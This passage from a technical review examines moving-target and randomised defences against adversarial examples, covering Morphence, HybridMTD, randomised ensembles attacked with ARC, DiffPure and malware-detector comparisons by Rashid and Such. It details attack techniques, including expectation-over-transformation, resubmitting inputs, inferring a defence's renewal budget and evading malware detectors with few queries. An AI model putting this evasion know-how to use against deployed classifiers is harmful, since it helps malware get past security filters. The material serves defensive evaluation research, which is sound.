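| FGSM | 36.62 | 38.78 | 46.82 | 46.82 |
| PGD | 14.47 | 10.28 | 28.19 | 52.04 |
| C&W | 1.34 | 40.91 | 45.08 | 44.67 |
| SPSA | 59.08 | 62.83 | 70.06 | 75.13 |

With the detector's stricter threshold, every PGD image reached the hardened models, compared with 44% at the looser one, and accuracy under PGD nearly doubled. Clean accuracy fell by almost four points. None of the gain under PGD comes from extra movement, since the pools and the renewal schedule did not change.

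But the FGSM, PGD and C&W attacks again used only the base model. On MNIST, Morphence-2.0 sent every PGD image to its hardened models and had 94.08% accuracy, while the single adversarially trained network had 4.14%. Such similar training is unlikely to produce hardened models that differ this much in robustness. The gap more likely arose because, as with C&W, the single network was tested on examples made using its own weights.

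SPSA queried the complete system, including the detector, but its objective did not include keeping an image's features close to normal. Amich and colleagues report no attack designed to do so. A white-box attacker could add the detector's distance to the objective, much as Carlini and Wagner did with earlier detectors. Evading the detector would be especially useful when nine of the ten models are hardened, because every image classified as harmless goes to the one ordinary model. The alarm in Song and colleagues' moving-target defence likewise depends on adversarial examples transferring poorly from the factory model.

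### HybridMTD and random voting

*HybridMTD* (Tahayori, Saad and colleagues, 2025) uses neither adversarial training nor detection. For each input, the system draws four neural networks at random from a pool of ten with different designs, giving 210 possible groups. It takes a majority vote of the four and settles ties at random. The tests used handwritten digits, tweets, network traffic records and heart signals.

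The white-box attacker knows all ten networks but builds each example to fool only four of them. If it fools exactly those four, and they agree on the wrong label, a single network drawn at random is right 60% of the time and a majority vote of three is right 67% of the time. If the example fools seven of the ten, a single network is right 30% of the time and the vote only 18%. Voting favours the majority, so it improves accuracy when most of the pool resists the attack and reduces it when most of the pool is fooled.

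Some of the reported gains are large. An attack that changes a few influential pixels cut a single network's accuracy on digits to 0.26%, but accuracy was 74.63% with a random draw and 94.93% with the vote. Other results are less informative because the attack was too weak. Under FGSM, the undefended network still classified 98.16% of digits correctly, compared with 98.69% for HybridMTD. On tweets, FGSM cut HybridMTD's accuracy from 66.1% to 22.18%, barely above the single network's 19.72%. Tahayori and colleagues explain that examples made for a few of the text models tended to fool most of the others.

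On the network-traffic data, a transfer attack left a random draw with 43.14% accuracy and the vote with 99.84%. The two figures can't come from the same examples and the same kind of random draw. If a randomly drawn network is right 43% of the time, four randomly drawn networks must all be wrong on at least 5.6% of inputs, however the mistakes are spread. A vote can't be right when every voter is wrong, so its accuracy could not exceed about 94%. The two tests must have differed in something besides voting, so the gap between their results doesn't measure what voting adds.

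Tahayori and colleagues leave attacks on more of the pool to future work. They consider that much access unrealistic, although their white-box attacker already has the weights of all ten networks and uses only four of them.

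## When the attacker knows every model in the pool

An attacker who has all ten of HybridMTD's networks has no reason to attack only four of them. The only thing the attacker doesn't know is the result of the next random draw. Some researchers have argued from game theory that this uncertainty can protect a system better than any fixed model could, and at first their experiments seemed to confirm it. Critics attribute the gains in those experiments to weak attacks.

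### Why a random choice might beat a fixed one

The game-theoretic case comes from *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020). In its game, the defender picks a classifier and the attacker alters inputs, within a size limit, to raise the classifier's error rate. The attacker also incurs a small penalty, either for each altered input or for the size of the changes. Without this penalty, the attacker might alter every input, even where this was pointless, and the game could settle into a trivial state in which the defender can do nothing about the damage.

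With the penalty, the game has no equilibrium if neither side randomises. Every classifier has a best attack against it, and the classifier that performs best against that attack has a new best attack of its own. Adversarial training goes through some of these steps but never reaches a classifier that resists every attack.

Pinot and colleagues' solution is to take a classifier *h*₁, find the best attack on it, and add a second classifier *h*₂ that does best against that attack. The attacker has more weaknesses to choose from, but many of the attacks work only part of the time. In their diagram, an attacker can push eight points across the boundary of the original classifier. Adversarial training stops five of these attacks but allows four new ones, leaving seven. Choosing between the two classifiers by coin toss leaves two attacks that always work, plus six old ones and three new ones that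 each work half the time, for an average of 6.5 successful attacks.

They prove that, for any fixed classifier, some mixture of this kind has a strictly lower worst-case risk, provided that *h*₁ answers often enough. The theorem doesn't give the size of the reduction or guarantee one for every pool a defender might have. It also assumes that the attacker doesn't randomise. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) drops that assumption and gives an example of a random classifier against which every attack fails half the time.

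Pinot and colleagues adversarially trained one network, generated adversarial examples against it, and trained a second network on those examples in the ordinary way. The first network answered 80% of queries and the second answered 20%. On CIFAR-10, the pair had 55% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, compared with 42% for the first network alone. On CIFAR-100, the pair had 40%, compared with 26%. Clean accuracy fell by two or three points.

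### Attacking the average

They had not used a careless attack. Plain PGD computes its gradient from a single random draw, and the next draw may give a different gradient. The standard remedy is expectation over transformation, or EOT, which averages the gradient over many draws before each step:

$$d_{k+1}=\operatorname{Proj}_\varepsilon\Big(d_k+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\Big(\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_x L(f_{r_j},\,x+d_k,\,y)\Big)\Big).$$

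Here each *r*ⱼ is one sample of the defence's random choices, such as which model it uses or what noise it adds, and *f* with that subscript is the resulting classifier. If the pool is small and the probabilities are public, the attacker can compute the exact average without sampling by weighting each model's gradient by its probability, as Pinot and colleagues did.

The attack that raises the average loss most is not always the one that makes the system wrong most often, as a pool of two simple models shows. One model calls a point positive if *x*₁ is above 0, the other if *x*₂ is above 0, and the defence picks between them with equal probability. The true label of the point (0.9, 0.9) is positive, and the attacker may move it by a distance of at most 1.

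| Position of the point | First model | Second model | Random choice is right | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.9), no attack | Right | Right | 100% | 0.34 |
| (−0.1, 0.9), step along one axis | Wrong | Right | 50% | 0.54 |
| (0.19, 0.19), diagonal step | Right | Right | 100% | 0.60 |

The table uses the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−x)), for each model. A step of length 1 along either axis fools one model, so a randomly chosen model is right half the time. No permitted step fools both, because that would take a step of length 1.27. The attack on the average loss weights both models equally and moves diagonally. It ends at (0.19, 0.19), where both models are less confident but still right, so the pool appears fully robust. More steps wouldn't help, because that point has the highest average loss within reach.

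A fixed model could instead call a point positive if *x*₁ + *x*₂ is above 0. Its boundary is also 1.27 away, so no permitted attack fools it on this point. When this point is attacked, either simple model alone is right 0% of the time, a random choice between them 50%, and the fixed sum, which combines the same two models, 100%. This doesn't contradict Pinot and colleagues' theorem, which concerns the risk over all inputs. Some other inputs will lie close enough to the sum's boundary for an attack to work.

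### Attacking the models one at a time

The example follows a drawing by Dbouk and Shanbhag, who proved that the problem is general for pools of linear two-class models. Each step of averaged PGD is equivalent to a step of ordinary PGD against an auxiliary classifier, a blend of the pool's models that the defence may never use. They call an attack consistent if it always finds an adversarial example when one exists within the limit and every model classifies the original input correctly. An adversarial example need only fool one model in the pool. Averaged PGD is not consistent, and it can also stall when the models' gradients cancel out.

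Some methods for building a diverse pool deliberately train the models so that their gradients point in different directions. This can make the averaged attack fail without making the pool any harder to fool.

Dbouk and Shanbhag's own attack, ARC, works through the pool model by model:

1. Start with the model that the defence uses most often.
2. Treat it as linear near the current input, and find the direction of the shortest route across its decision boundary.
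3. Add that direction to the perturbation found so far, with enough weight to cross the boundary if it is within reach, and scale the result to the permitted size.
4. Keep the new perturbation unless it raises the pool's expected accuracy.
5. Go on to the next model, and repeat the whole cycle for a set number of rounds.

The check in step 4 counts wrong answers instead of adding up losses. On the point (0.9, 0.9), ARC steps along one axis and immediately halves the accuracy. Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that ARC is consistent for linear two-class models, but the evidence for deep networks is experimental.

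They rebuilt Pinot and colleagues' defence with several networks and datasets. The table shows robust accuracy in percent against L-infinity perturbations of up to 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the other datasets. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset and network | Single adversarially trained model, PGD | Random pair, averaged PGD | Random pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.66 | 61.10 | 40.71 |
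| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 49.02 | 57.82 | 42.93 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88 | 63.86 | 48.65 |
| SVHN, ResNet-20 | 53.55 | 65.99 | 52.01 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 22.29 | 33.37 | 17.45 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.33 | 35.92 | 19.54 |

The first pair looked 15 points better than the single model but turned out to be five points worse. The same pattern holds in every row and for L2 attacks. Giving averaged PGD ten random restarts made it slightly weaker on the ResNet-20 pair, which kept 62.95%. This suggests that the attack is maximising the wrong quantity, since restarts would normally help an attack that was merely getting stuck.

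The comparison slightly disadvantages the pairs, because they were tested with ARC and the single models with PGD. In Dbouk and Shanbhag's later work, a single ResNet-20 with adversarial training kept only 41.99% accuracy under a version of ARC, so part of the pairs' five-point deficit may come from the stronger attack. It is still fairly safe to conclude that the pairs do worse, because when Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the probabilities and tested every setting with ARC, the pool always did best when it never used the second network.

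Dbouk and Shanbhag's second experiment, which matters more for moving-target defence, used three CIFAR-10 networks that other researchers had trained to have different weaknesses. Each network correctly classified about 87% of the adversarial examples made against the others, but almost none of those made against itself. If an attacker targeted one network at a time and the defender chose among the three at random, accuracy would be about 58%. Averaged PGD reduced it to 43.36%, and ARC to 14.88%. Many examples could fool several networks at once, but attacks on a single network seldom produced them.

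A low transfer rate between models is weak evidence that a defence will withstand an attacker who has the whole pool. MTDeep's differential immunity has this limitation because Sengupta and colleagues calculate it from attacks on individual networks. The Morphence results don't test this case either, because the supposedly white-box attacker had only the base model.

### When mixing helps

The failure of one pair of networks doesn't settle whether random choice can work in principle. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when it does for two models. Let η₁ and η₂ be the shares of inputs on which an attacker can make each model wrong. Let *P* be the share of inputs for which each model has an adversarial example but no single example fools both. Mixing beats the better model if and only if

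$$P>|\eta_1-\eta_2|,$$

and the best mixture is then an even split, with a risk of

$$\tfrac12(\eta_1+\eta_2-P).$$

Suppose an attacker can fool each of two models on half of all images, and *P* is 10%. Using each model half the time, at random, lowers the risk from 50% to 45%. If the attacker can instead fool the second model on 65% of images, the 15-point gap between the models exceeds *P*, and the defender should always use the first. In practice *P* tends to be small, because adversarial examples transfer between models.

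When the attacker can choose a different perturbation for each image, the defender's best strategy with two models is always to split evenly between them or use only one. MTDeep's mix of 29% and 71% was for an attacker who had to choose one attack and use it on every image.

The theory also explains why Pinot and colleagues' pair failed. Its second network had ordinary training, and Dbouk and Shanbhag assume that such a network has no robustness. If so, an ordinary attack on each network would have been enough to show that the averaged attack missed some successful adversarial examples. PGD fooled the first network on 58% of CIFAR-10 images. On those, the attacker can submit the example made for the first network, and the pair is right at most 20% of the time. On the other 42%, the attacker can target the second network, and the pair is right at most 80% of the time. The pair's robust accuracy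 is therefore at most 45%, ten points below the published figure.

Larger pools have more room to gain in theory. With the risks in order from lowest to highest, a random draw from *M* models has a risk of at least

$$\min_{k}\frac{\eta_k}{k},$$

and never more than that of the worst model. Ten models that are each vulnerable on half of all images could in principle bring the risk down to 5%, if no example ever fooled two of them. The upper limit is useful too. If all the models are about equally robust, choosing among them at random can't do much harm, whereas Dbouk and Shanbhag show that averaging their outputs carries no such guarantee.

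To address this, they propose a training method called BARRE. The first model gets standard adversarial training. Each later model starts as a copy of the previous one and trains on examples that fool the current random pool, which includes the new model. This keeps every member fairly robust while making their remaining weaknesses more different.

With five ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, BARRE raised robust accuracy under ARC from 41.99% to 47.35%, and clean accuracy from 73.18% to 76.28%. With four of the larger ResNet-18 networks, robust accuracy rose from 48.72% to 52.13%. Much of this gain doesn't require BARRE, since choosing randomly among networks that were adversarially trained separately gave robust accuracies of 45.77% and 51.43%, respectively.

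These gains appear real when tested with ARC, though Dbouk and Shanbhag designed both the attack and the defence. The gains are also far from the theoretical limit, since five networks as robust as the first ResNet-20 could reach about 88% robust accuracy if their weaknesses never overlapped. The gains don't depend on randomness either. A fixed ensemble that averages four ResNet-18 networks had 52.15% robust accuracy, practically the same as BARRE's 52.13% with four. The advantage of choosing a network at random is that only one has to run for each query.

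### Random changes to the input

Many defences keep one model and randomise the input, for example by rotating or rescaling it. Each random setting then behaves like a separate model in a very large pool. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) used ordinary PGD, without EOT, to attack five defences of this general kind that earlier researchers had broken with EOT. With smaller steps or more of them, PGD succeeded on 96% to 100% of images. Against random resizing and padding, it needed 200 gradient computations, compared with 30,000 for the earlier EOT attack.

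Plain PGD works because the defence makes a new random draw at each step, so a long run averages over the randomness even without EOT. Gao and colleagues argue that these defences had too little randomness to hinder even an attacker who ignored it, but they don't recommend testing without EOT.

More randomness runs into a second problem. A model that gives different answers for different random settings will often be wrong on harmless inputs. The defender therefore trains it to give the same answer whatever the setting, and the better this works, the less difference the randomness makes to an attacker. Gao and colleagues proved this trade-off for a simple case. Inputs are single numbers, with one class spread around −1 and the other around +1, and the classifier goes by the sign. The defence adds a random number with a mean of 1 to each input. If both the classes and the added number have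 a variance of 1, and the attacker can shift an input by 0.5, their formulas give these results:

| Classifier | Right without attack | Right under attack | Share of right answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Random shift | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Random shift, retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Vote over many random shifts | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

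Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the last column, where the random shift helps at first but loses its effect as the defender restores accuracy. Robustness is usually defined as the share of all inputs still classified correctly under attack. By that definition, the random shift never helps and only makes the classifier wrong more often before any attack. The model is deliberately simple, but it shows how a defence can seem robust if a study counts only the inputs classified correctly before the attack.

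Defenders who add noise have a stronger reply when they can prove a limit on the damage. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of the input. If the attacker moves the input by an L2 distance *a*, the probability of any particular answer can change by at most

$$2\Phi\!\left(\frac{a}{2\sigma}\right)-1,$$

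where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An attacker who can move an input by one standard deviation can therefore lower expected accuracy by at most 38 points, whatever the method. On CIFAR-10, Pinot and colleagues report models with over 82% clean accuracy and a guaranteed 45% at an L2 distance of 0.5. No cleverer attack can undo this, but the guarantee covers average accuracy over fresh draws, not an attacker who keeps trying until one draw goes wrong.

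### The dispute over DiffPure

DiffPure is the best-known recent defence with a random component. It adds noise to an image, uses a diffusion model (an image generator that turns noise into pictures step by step) to remove the noise, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The DiffPure paper reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Two later groups measured 46.84% and 45.83% using EOT and stronger attacks.

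Lucas and colleagues tested how much of this protection comes from randomness. They made DiffPure use the same noise every time and attacked it with PGD, using the published code. It kept 67% accuracy, against 88% for the original with random noise. A version that alternated between two noise patterns kept 83%, and one with three patterns matched unlimited randomness. They concluded that most of the protection comes from the denoising, which a fixed defence can do equally well.

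Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, concluded the opposite. When they gave the attacker the exact random numbers the defence would use, diffusion defences lost most of their robustness. A version that is random only when it adds noise lost almost all of its robustness once the attacker knew that noise. A version that is also random when it removes noise kept a good part of its robustness until the attacker knew the random numbers for both steps. Liu and Wei (2025) later reported, in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, that controlling the randomness reduced robustness to 16.8%.

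The figures of 67% and 16.8% are both for this kind of defence with its randomness fixed, so the attacks must explain much of the difference. Lucas and colleagues reused the original code for estimating gradients, and later studies found that the original evaluation had overestimated DiffPure's robustness. An attacker can average exactly over three known noise patterns, so if three patterns protect as well as unlimited random ones, as their results suggest, the attack was probably weak. The later evidence therefore favours Liu and colleagues on how much DiffPure depends on randomness.

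The 16.8% figure applies only if the attacker learns the seed of the random number generator, because an ordinary white-box attacker doesn't see the draws in advance. Against other attackers, randomness protects the model as long as no attack can overcome it, and Liu and Wei found that EOT often can't. In their measurements, a fresh draw of noise affected the output about 170 times as much as the attacker's changes to the image did. The average gradient over such different outputs is a poor guide to the best attack on any one of them.

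Liu and Wei also found that some protection remains when the noise is fixed. In that case, the diffusion model squeezes nearby images together, shrinking the radius of a neighbourhood from about 1.00 to 0.24, so the attacker's changes have less effect on what reaches the classifier. Despite its name, DiffPure moves attacked images further from the originals, increasing the average distance from 1.08 to 3.64. Liu and colleagues suggest training the diffusion model on adversarial perturbations, which would add to the protection that doesn't depend on secrecy.

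Testing such defences properly takes a lot of computation. *ADBM* (2024) used 200 PGD steps with 20 random samples each, which for the original DiffPure means running the diffusion network 400,000 times for a single image. Results also vary from run to run. *Keep It Real* (2025) attacked a weaker version with nine diffusion steps and estimated its worst-case accuracy at 14.1%, partly because the defence sometimes misclassified images that it otherwise got right. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) found that scores based on one run per image can be highly unstable, even when the attack used EOT, and also reported results based on 50 runs. A robustness figure for a randomised defence means little unless the study states how many runs it used to judge each example.

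*TARO* (2026) tested two standard diffusion defences on CIFAR-10 against DiffBreak, an attack that makes smooth changes to an image and measures them by how similar the result looks to the original instead of by a norm. Both defences fell to 0.0%. The paper's own defence held up much better in the same test, but each of the three trials used only 64 images because the test requires so much computation.

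### Submitting the same input again

Lucas and colleagues' other objection applies even if no attack can exploit the average. Suppose that a random defence classifies a certain adversarial example correctly with probability *p*. If the attacker submits it *N* times and the draws are independent, the chance that every answer is right is

$$p^N.$$

With *p* = 0.9, the chance that the defence holds on all 20 tries is 12%, so the attacker succeeds at least once in 88% of cases. At this point the attacker needs no gradients, weights or confidence scores, and only has to resend the same file. A fixed defence that is right on 90% of such inputs gives the same answer each time an input is resent, so it still resists 90% of them after 20 tries.

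Lucas and colleagues confirmed this with randomised smoothing. Its answers are quite stable with 100 noisy copies per vote, the setting in the original design, but repeated tries still brought its accuracy below that of a version that used the same noise every time. *ADS-C* (2026) avoids fresh randomness for the same reason in a related setting, where a company slightly distorts its model's outputs to stop customers from copying the model. A customer could remove fresh random distortion by repeating a query and combining the answers, so the method always distorts a given input in the same way. The drawback is that the same inputs get a wrong answer every time.

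A defender can often keep the benefits of randomness without letting an attacker succeed by repeating a query. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proposes drawing a set of random values once, before deployment, and answering every query by a majority vote of the classifier's outputs under those values. The paper proves that the resulting fixed classifier can retain the random one's performance. But like HybridMTD's vote, this helps only against examples that fool a minority of the draws.

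This is compatible with Goodfellow's argument that fixed models are dangerous because an attacker can repeatedly exploit the same mistake, since the two arguments concern attackers with different goals. Suppose again that the random defence is right 90% of the time on every attacked input, while the fixed one is always right on 90% of inputs and always wrong on the rest. An attacker who needs a single success, such as getting one malicious program past a filter, does better against the random defence. But if the attacker needs thousands of successes and can choose the input, the fixed defence is easier to exploit, because about ten tries are enough to find an input that always works, whereas the random defence never lets through more than about one submission in ten.

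A pool that gives the same answer to the same input until it is renewed, such as Morphence's, is a compromise between the two. An attacker gains nothing by repeating a failed input before the renewal, and a successful input may stop working after it.

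## When the attacker can only query or copy the system

Most attackers don't know the weights of the models in a pool or the probabilities with which the defence picks each one. They see labels, and may have some of the training data. Moving-target defence is most likely to work against these attackers, because what they learn from one answer may no longer hold for the next. Rashid and Such tested this on malware detectors in a 2023 preprint, revised in 2025. They compared four moving-target defences, including their own, StratDef, so the comparison is independent only for the other three.

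### Defences, data and the evasion rate

The four moving-target defences are MTDeep, DeepMTD, Morphence and StratDef. Three fixed defences are included for comparison. Two are ensembles of StratDef's models, one using majority voting and the other veto voting, which labels a sample as malware if any model does. The third is a neural network trained with ready-made adversarial examples, up to a quarter as many as its ordinary training samples. It is probably a weak representative of adversarial training, because Rashid and Such made these examples against other models, whereas Mądry and colleagues' method requires training on attacks against the network's own current weights.

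| Dataset | Platform | Programs, half of them malware | Features | Malware samples attacked | Permitted changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | Android | 11,120 | 58,975 | 229 | Add or remove features |
| SLEIPNIR | Windows | 39,392 | 22,761 | 230 | Add features only |
| AndroZoo | Android | 31,556 | 10,000 | 234 | Add or remove features |

The black-box attacker sees only labels, and the grey-box attacker also has the training data. Neither knows that the target is a moving-target defence. The experiments alter lists of features instead of working programs. Rashid and Such reversed any change that would break the rules for a platform, but this is only a minimum check that the malware would still run.

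For transfer attacks, they define the evasion rate as

$$\frac{\text{adversarial examples that evade the target}}{\text{adversarial examples that evade the substitute models}}.$$

The evasion rate for a transfer attack leaves out examples that fail against the attacker's own substitutes. If an attacker starts with 200 malicious programs, produces 40 examples that fool the substitutes, and gets 36 of those past the target, the evasion rate is 90%, although only 18% of the programs got through. Query attacks use no substitutes, so their rate is presumably the share of malware samples that got through. A 90% rate therefore means more for a query attack than for a transfer attack.

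### Copying the detector

The table gives average evasion rates in percent, with the highest rate against any defence in brackets.

| Attack | Attacker | DREBIN | SLEIPNIR | AndroZoo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Black-box | 56 (96.3) | 12.9 (42.3) | 50.3 (96.1) |
| Query | Black-box | 72 (99) | 69 (91) | 90.3 (100) |
| Query | Grey-box | 84.6 (99) | 91 (94) | 79.6 (100) |
| Same changes reused on several programs | Grey-box | 20 (77) | 4.7 (21) | 3.3 (14.1) |

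The transfer averages include two older strategies that use only neural networks as substitutes and reached about 50% on the Android datasets. Rashid and Such's strategy uses four types of model and submits only examples that fool at least three of them. It exceeded 65% against most defences on the same data and produced all the peaks in the first row. Submitting examples that fool several different types of model makes sense against a target that may switch models, even if the attacker doesn't know whether it does.

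The attacker needs very few labelled samples to build a useful copy. With more than about 100, the evasion rate was over 80% against nearly all the moving-target defences on AndroZoo. With only two, it was about 40% on both Android datasets. An attacker can't learn much about a particular detector from two labels, so a good part of this success probably comes from weaknesses that malware detectors share, which changing the model doesn't remove.

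The grey-box transfer attack supports the same conclusion. This attacker trains substitute models on the leaked data and doesn't query the target until the adversarial examples are finished, so there is no earlier reconnaissance for a moving-target defence to make out of date. The evasion rate was 55% or more across the moving-target defences on DREBIN, and mostly above 80% on AndroZoo.

Against the stronger defences, having the training data helped attackers less than querying the target did. Rashid and Such suggest that substitute models trained on the target's answers resemble it more closely, and that those trained on a large dataset may overfit. On SLEIPNIR, the grey-box attack worked best with a quarter of the training data.

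Two moving-target defences, StratDef and Morphence, did well against transfer attacks. The black-box attack evaded StratDef less than 1% of the time on AndroZoo, and its evasion rate against Morphence averaged about 1% on SLEIPNIR. The grey-box attack never evaded StratDef on SLEIPNIR, although its evasion rate reached over 95% against the weakest defences there.

Fixed defences often resisted copying as well as moving-target defences did, so whether a defence was designed to move was a poor guide to how well it would resist. On DREBIN, most of the other defences were no better than the adversarially trained network. On AndroZoo, StratDef, the voting ensembles and the adversarially trained network all held up much better than the other three moving-target defences.

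### Searching with queries

In the query attacks, the black-box attacker copies randomly chosen features from harmless programs into the malware, while the grey-box attacker starts with the most common ones. Each attack can use up to 500 queries. Against most defences, evasion took fewer than 100 queries on average on DREBIN and AndroZoo, and fewer than 150 on SLEIPNIR. Knowing which features to try first brought the average below 80 on DREBIN and cut it by 44% on SLEIPNIR. Rashid and Such also report that this knowledge raised the evasion rate by about 20%. Their average evasion rates support this for SLEIPNIR, but the average for AndroZoo fell by almost 11 percentage points.

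Morphence was set to replace its pool of models after 1,000 queries, so an attacker limited to 100 queries per program could finish ten attacks before the pool changed. Morphence did slightly better than the other moving-target defences against query attacks, mainly when the query limit was low.

StratDef and veto voting did best against the black-box attacker on DREBIN, with evasion rates of about 20%. DeepMTD, MTDeep, majority voting and the adversarially trained network gave little protection. StratDef and majority voting use the same models, so the difference between them again comes from how they use those models to produce a prediction.

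StratDef's excellent result against transfer attacks on AndroZoo didn't carry over to the black-box query attack, which had an average evasion rate of 90.3% across seven defences on that dataset. Even if the attack always evaded the other six, it must have evaded StratDef at least 32% of the time. The same arithmetic gives a worse result for Morphence on SLEIPNIR. The grey-box query attack averaged 91% there and peaked at 94%, so its rate was at least 73% against each of the seven defences. Rashid and Such still describe veto voting as robust in that test, which is hard to reconcile with the average they report.

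The grey-box query attack evaded an undefended network 98.6% of the time on DREBIN and 99.5% on SLEIPNIR. It succeeded every time when the networks used only 500 features, so the large number of features doesn't seem to explain why these attacks are so easy.

### Using the same example again

A moving-target defence could still limit the damage if a successful example soon stopped working. To test this, Rashid and Such submitted each successful example 100 times and counted how often it evaded the defence. This repeat evasion rate averaged 100% for every defence except StratDef.

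| Attack on StratDef (black-box) | DREBIN | SLEIPNIR | AndroZoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | 95% | 53% | 65.4% |
| Query | 100% | 53.9% | 53.5% |

Halving the repeat evasion rate does little against an attacker who needs only one success. If an example works on 53% of submissions and the draws are independent, five submissions give a 98% chance of at least one success.

On DREBIN, successful adversarial examples almost always kept working when repeated, so StratDef's low evasion rate there probably comes more from good models than from switching between them. Ryan, Kurlandski and Mathews (2026) give a possible reason in *Towards moving target defense for IoT malware detection*, a review focused on internet-connected devices. They calculated that in some of StratDef's settings for a strong attacker, one model answers 98.6% of queries and a single alternative answers the rest. Such an uneven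 mix would produce repeat rates close to 100%, as on DREBIN. Rates near 53% require a more even mix, so StratDef must have switched between models more on the other two datasets.

Most of the tests behind Morphence's 100% average would have finished before the pool changed, because 100 submissions are only a tenth of its query budget. But if the repeated submissions counted towards the budget, the pool should have changed during about one test in ten. The 100% average would then mean that old examples usually worked on the new pool, or that the new pool was late.

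### Finding out whether a defence moves

The attackers in these tests didn't know that the target might move, but they could have found out by repeating queries. Rashid and Such sent each defence the same inputs 100 times and checked whether the answers changed. StratDef's answers varied by 5.7% on average on DREBIN and 2.7% on SLEIPNIR. The voting ensembles' answers hardly varied, which is by design, but those of MTDeep and DeepMTD hardly varied either, even though both defences are supposed to move.

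MTDeep had a pool of five neural networks, but on malware the solution to its game was always to answer every query with the same network. This can be the correct solution, but it makes the system an ordinary fixed classifier with four unused networks, so the attacker faces no uncertainty.

DeepMTD makes new models only when the system is idle, and Rashid and Such took the lack of variation as a sign that it wasn't renewing them effectively. Ryan and colleagues point out that the comparison leaves unclear how often DeepMTD's models changed, if at all. Its poor results may therefore come from a fixed vote among 20 similar networks, which would make them weak evidence about renewal.

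Morphence renews its pool, but an outsider can estimate when. Rashid and Such submitted one input 10,000 times to a lightly used copy of the system. The answer was different from about query 3,000 to 5,000 and again from 7,000 to 8,000. The shorter stretch lasted 1,000 queries, which correctly implied that the budget was no larger than that. An attacker who knows the budget can collect labels or run a search within it, while Morphence behaves as a fixed classifier. The evasion rates above come from attacks that didn't use this advantage.

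This experiment also suggests that a renewal may change little. There should have been nine renewals over 10,000 queries, but the answer to this input switched only about four times. This is only one input, and others might behave differently.

Rashid and Such recommend that movement should not depend only on what users do. A query budget lets an attacker influence when the pool changes. Ryan and colleagues describe how an attacker could also stop it changing, by flooding the system with queries that take up the computing time needed to train new models. The system then has to keep the old pool or retire it without a replacement. DeepMTD has a similar weakness because it relies on idle time, and a busy system may never be idle.

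The other recommendations are to mix different types of model, to assume that settings such as the query budget will leak, and to add a detector that monitors the stream of queries. The detector would have to withstand attacks like Feng and colleagues', which use refusals as feedback. The 2023 preprint advised against using moving-target defences that behave statically. The 2025 version also recommends checking that a deployed defence really moves. That check would have revealed the problem with MTDeep before anyone attacked it.

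### Robustness and false alarms

Veto voting was among the hardest defences to evade, because the attacker has to fool every model at once. But any single model can also cause a false alarm. If five models each wrongly flag 2% of harmless programs, and their mistakes are independent, veto voting wrongly flags 9.6%.

Rashid and Such sent each defence more than 1,000 queries in several mixtures, with adversarial examples making up between 10% and 90% of the queries. Veto voting had a much higher false positive rate than most of the other defences in every mixture. Morphence's rate was also raised, which makes its resistance to transfer attacks on SLEIPNIR less impressive, because a detector that labels more programs malicious is harder to evade for that reason alone. StratDef balanced robustness and false alarms better, and this is probably the strongest result in its favour.

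The accuracy figures from these mixtures somewhat overstate how well the defences work. The hostile queries came from the grey-box transfer attack, which was less effective than the query attack. The other queries were half malware and half harmless programs. Most computers handle far more harmless files than malware, so false alarms would be a larger share of alarms in practice.

### What the comparison left out

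Ryan and colleagues separate "naive" moving-target defences, which choose among a fixed set of models, from "full" ones, which generate new models while in service. MTDeep and StratDef are naive. Of the two full defences in the comparison, DeepMTD may never have renewed its models, and Morphence used a pool of four models rather than the ten in its designers' main tests. The comparison is therefore good evidence against several existing systems, but weak evidence about how well rapid renewal works.

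They also criticise it for testing the original designs and leaving out later ones. Sardino, from DeepMTD's designers, creates a new group of networks between camera frames, taking milliseconds instead of DeepMTD's roughly 45 minutes. An attacker would have no fixed pool to search against. Sardino is fast because it generates the networks' weights directly and skips the accuracy check. Its published results come from its own designers, and it classifies road signs, not malware. Even with very fast renewal, the grey-box transfer attack would still largely work if the new models share the old ones' weaknesses.

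*MTDroid* (2024) is a later defence for Android malware. It draws on seven types of model, takes a majority vote among selected variants, and retrains after a series of queries or too many failures. Using more types of model fits Rashid and Such's advice. But as Ryan and colleagues note, a deployed detector can't easily count its failures, because it has no record of the malware it missed. They also found no method for labelling the new samples MTDroid adds to its training data. Their search found only four full moving-target defences among 122 papers of interest, and they ran no attacks on those defences.

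### Images need more queries

An image attack makes many small changes, so it usually needs more queries than an attack that adds or removes whole program features. Renewing the pool after every 1,000 queries could therefore interrupt image attacks much more often. If the attacker is the only user and starts at a random point in the 1,000-query budget, a search of 100 queries has a 10% chance of being interrupted by a renewal. The chance is 90% for a search of 900 queries, about what one attack on an undefended CIFAR-10 model takes. An attacker who has worked out the budget could start just after a renewal and finish before the next one, but attacks that need tens of thousands of queries would have to continue across many pools.

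Other users' queries also use up the budget, which helps the defender. On a busy service, the pool might change several times even during a short attack, if training is fast enough.

Interrupting an attack helps only if the attacker loses progress. In Amich and Eshete's tests, most examples that fooled one pool failed on later pools when the images were handwritten digits, but not when they were photographs. An attacker working with photographs could probably reuse much of an unfinished search against the next pool, though nobody tested this directly. Renewing the pool is therefore more likely to help with photographs if successive pools are made less alike.

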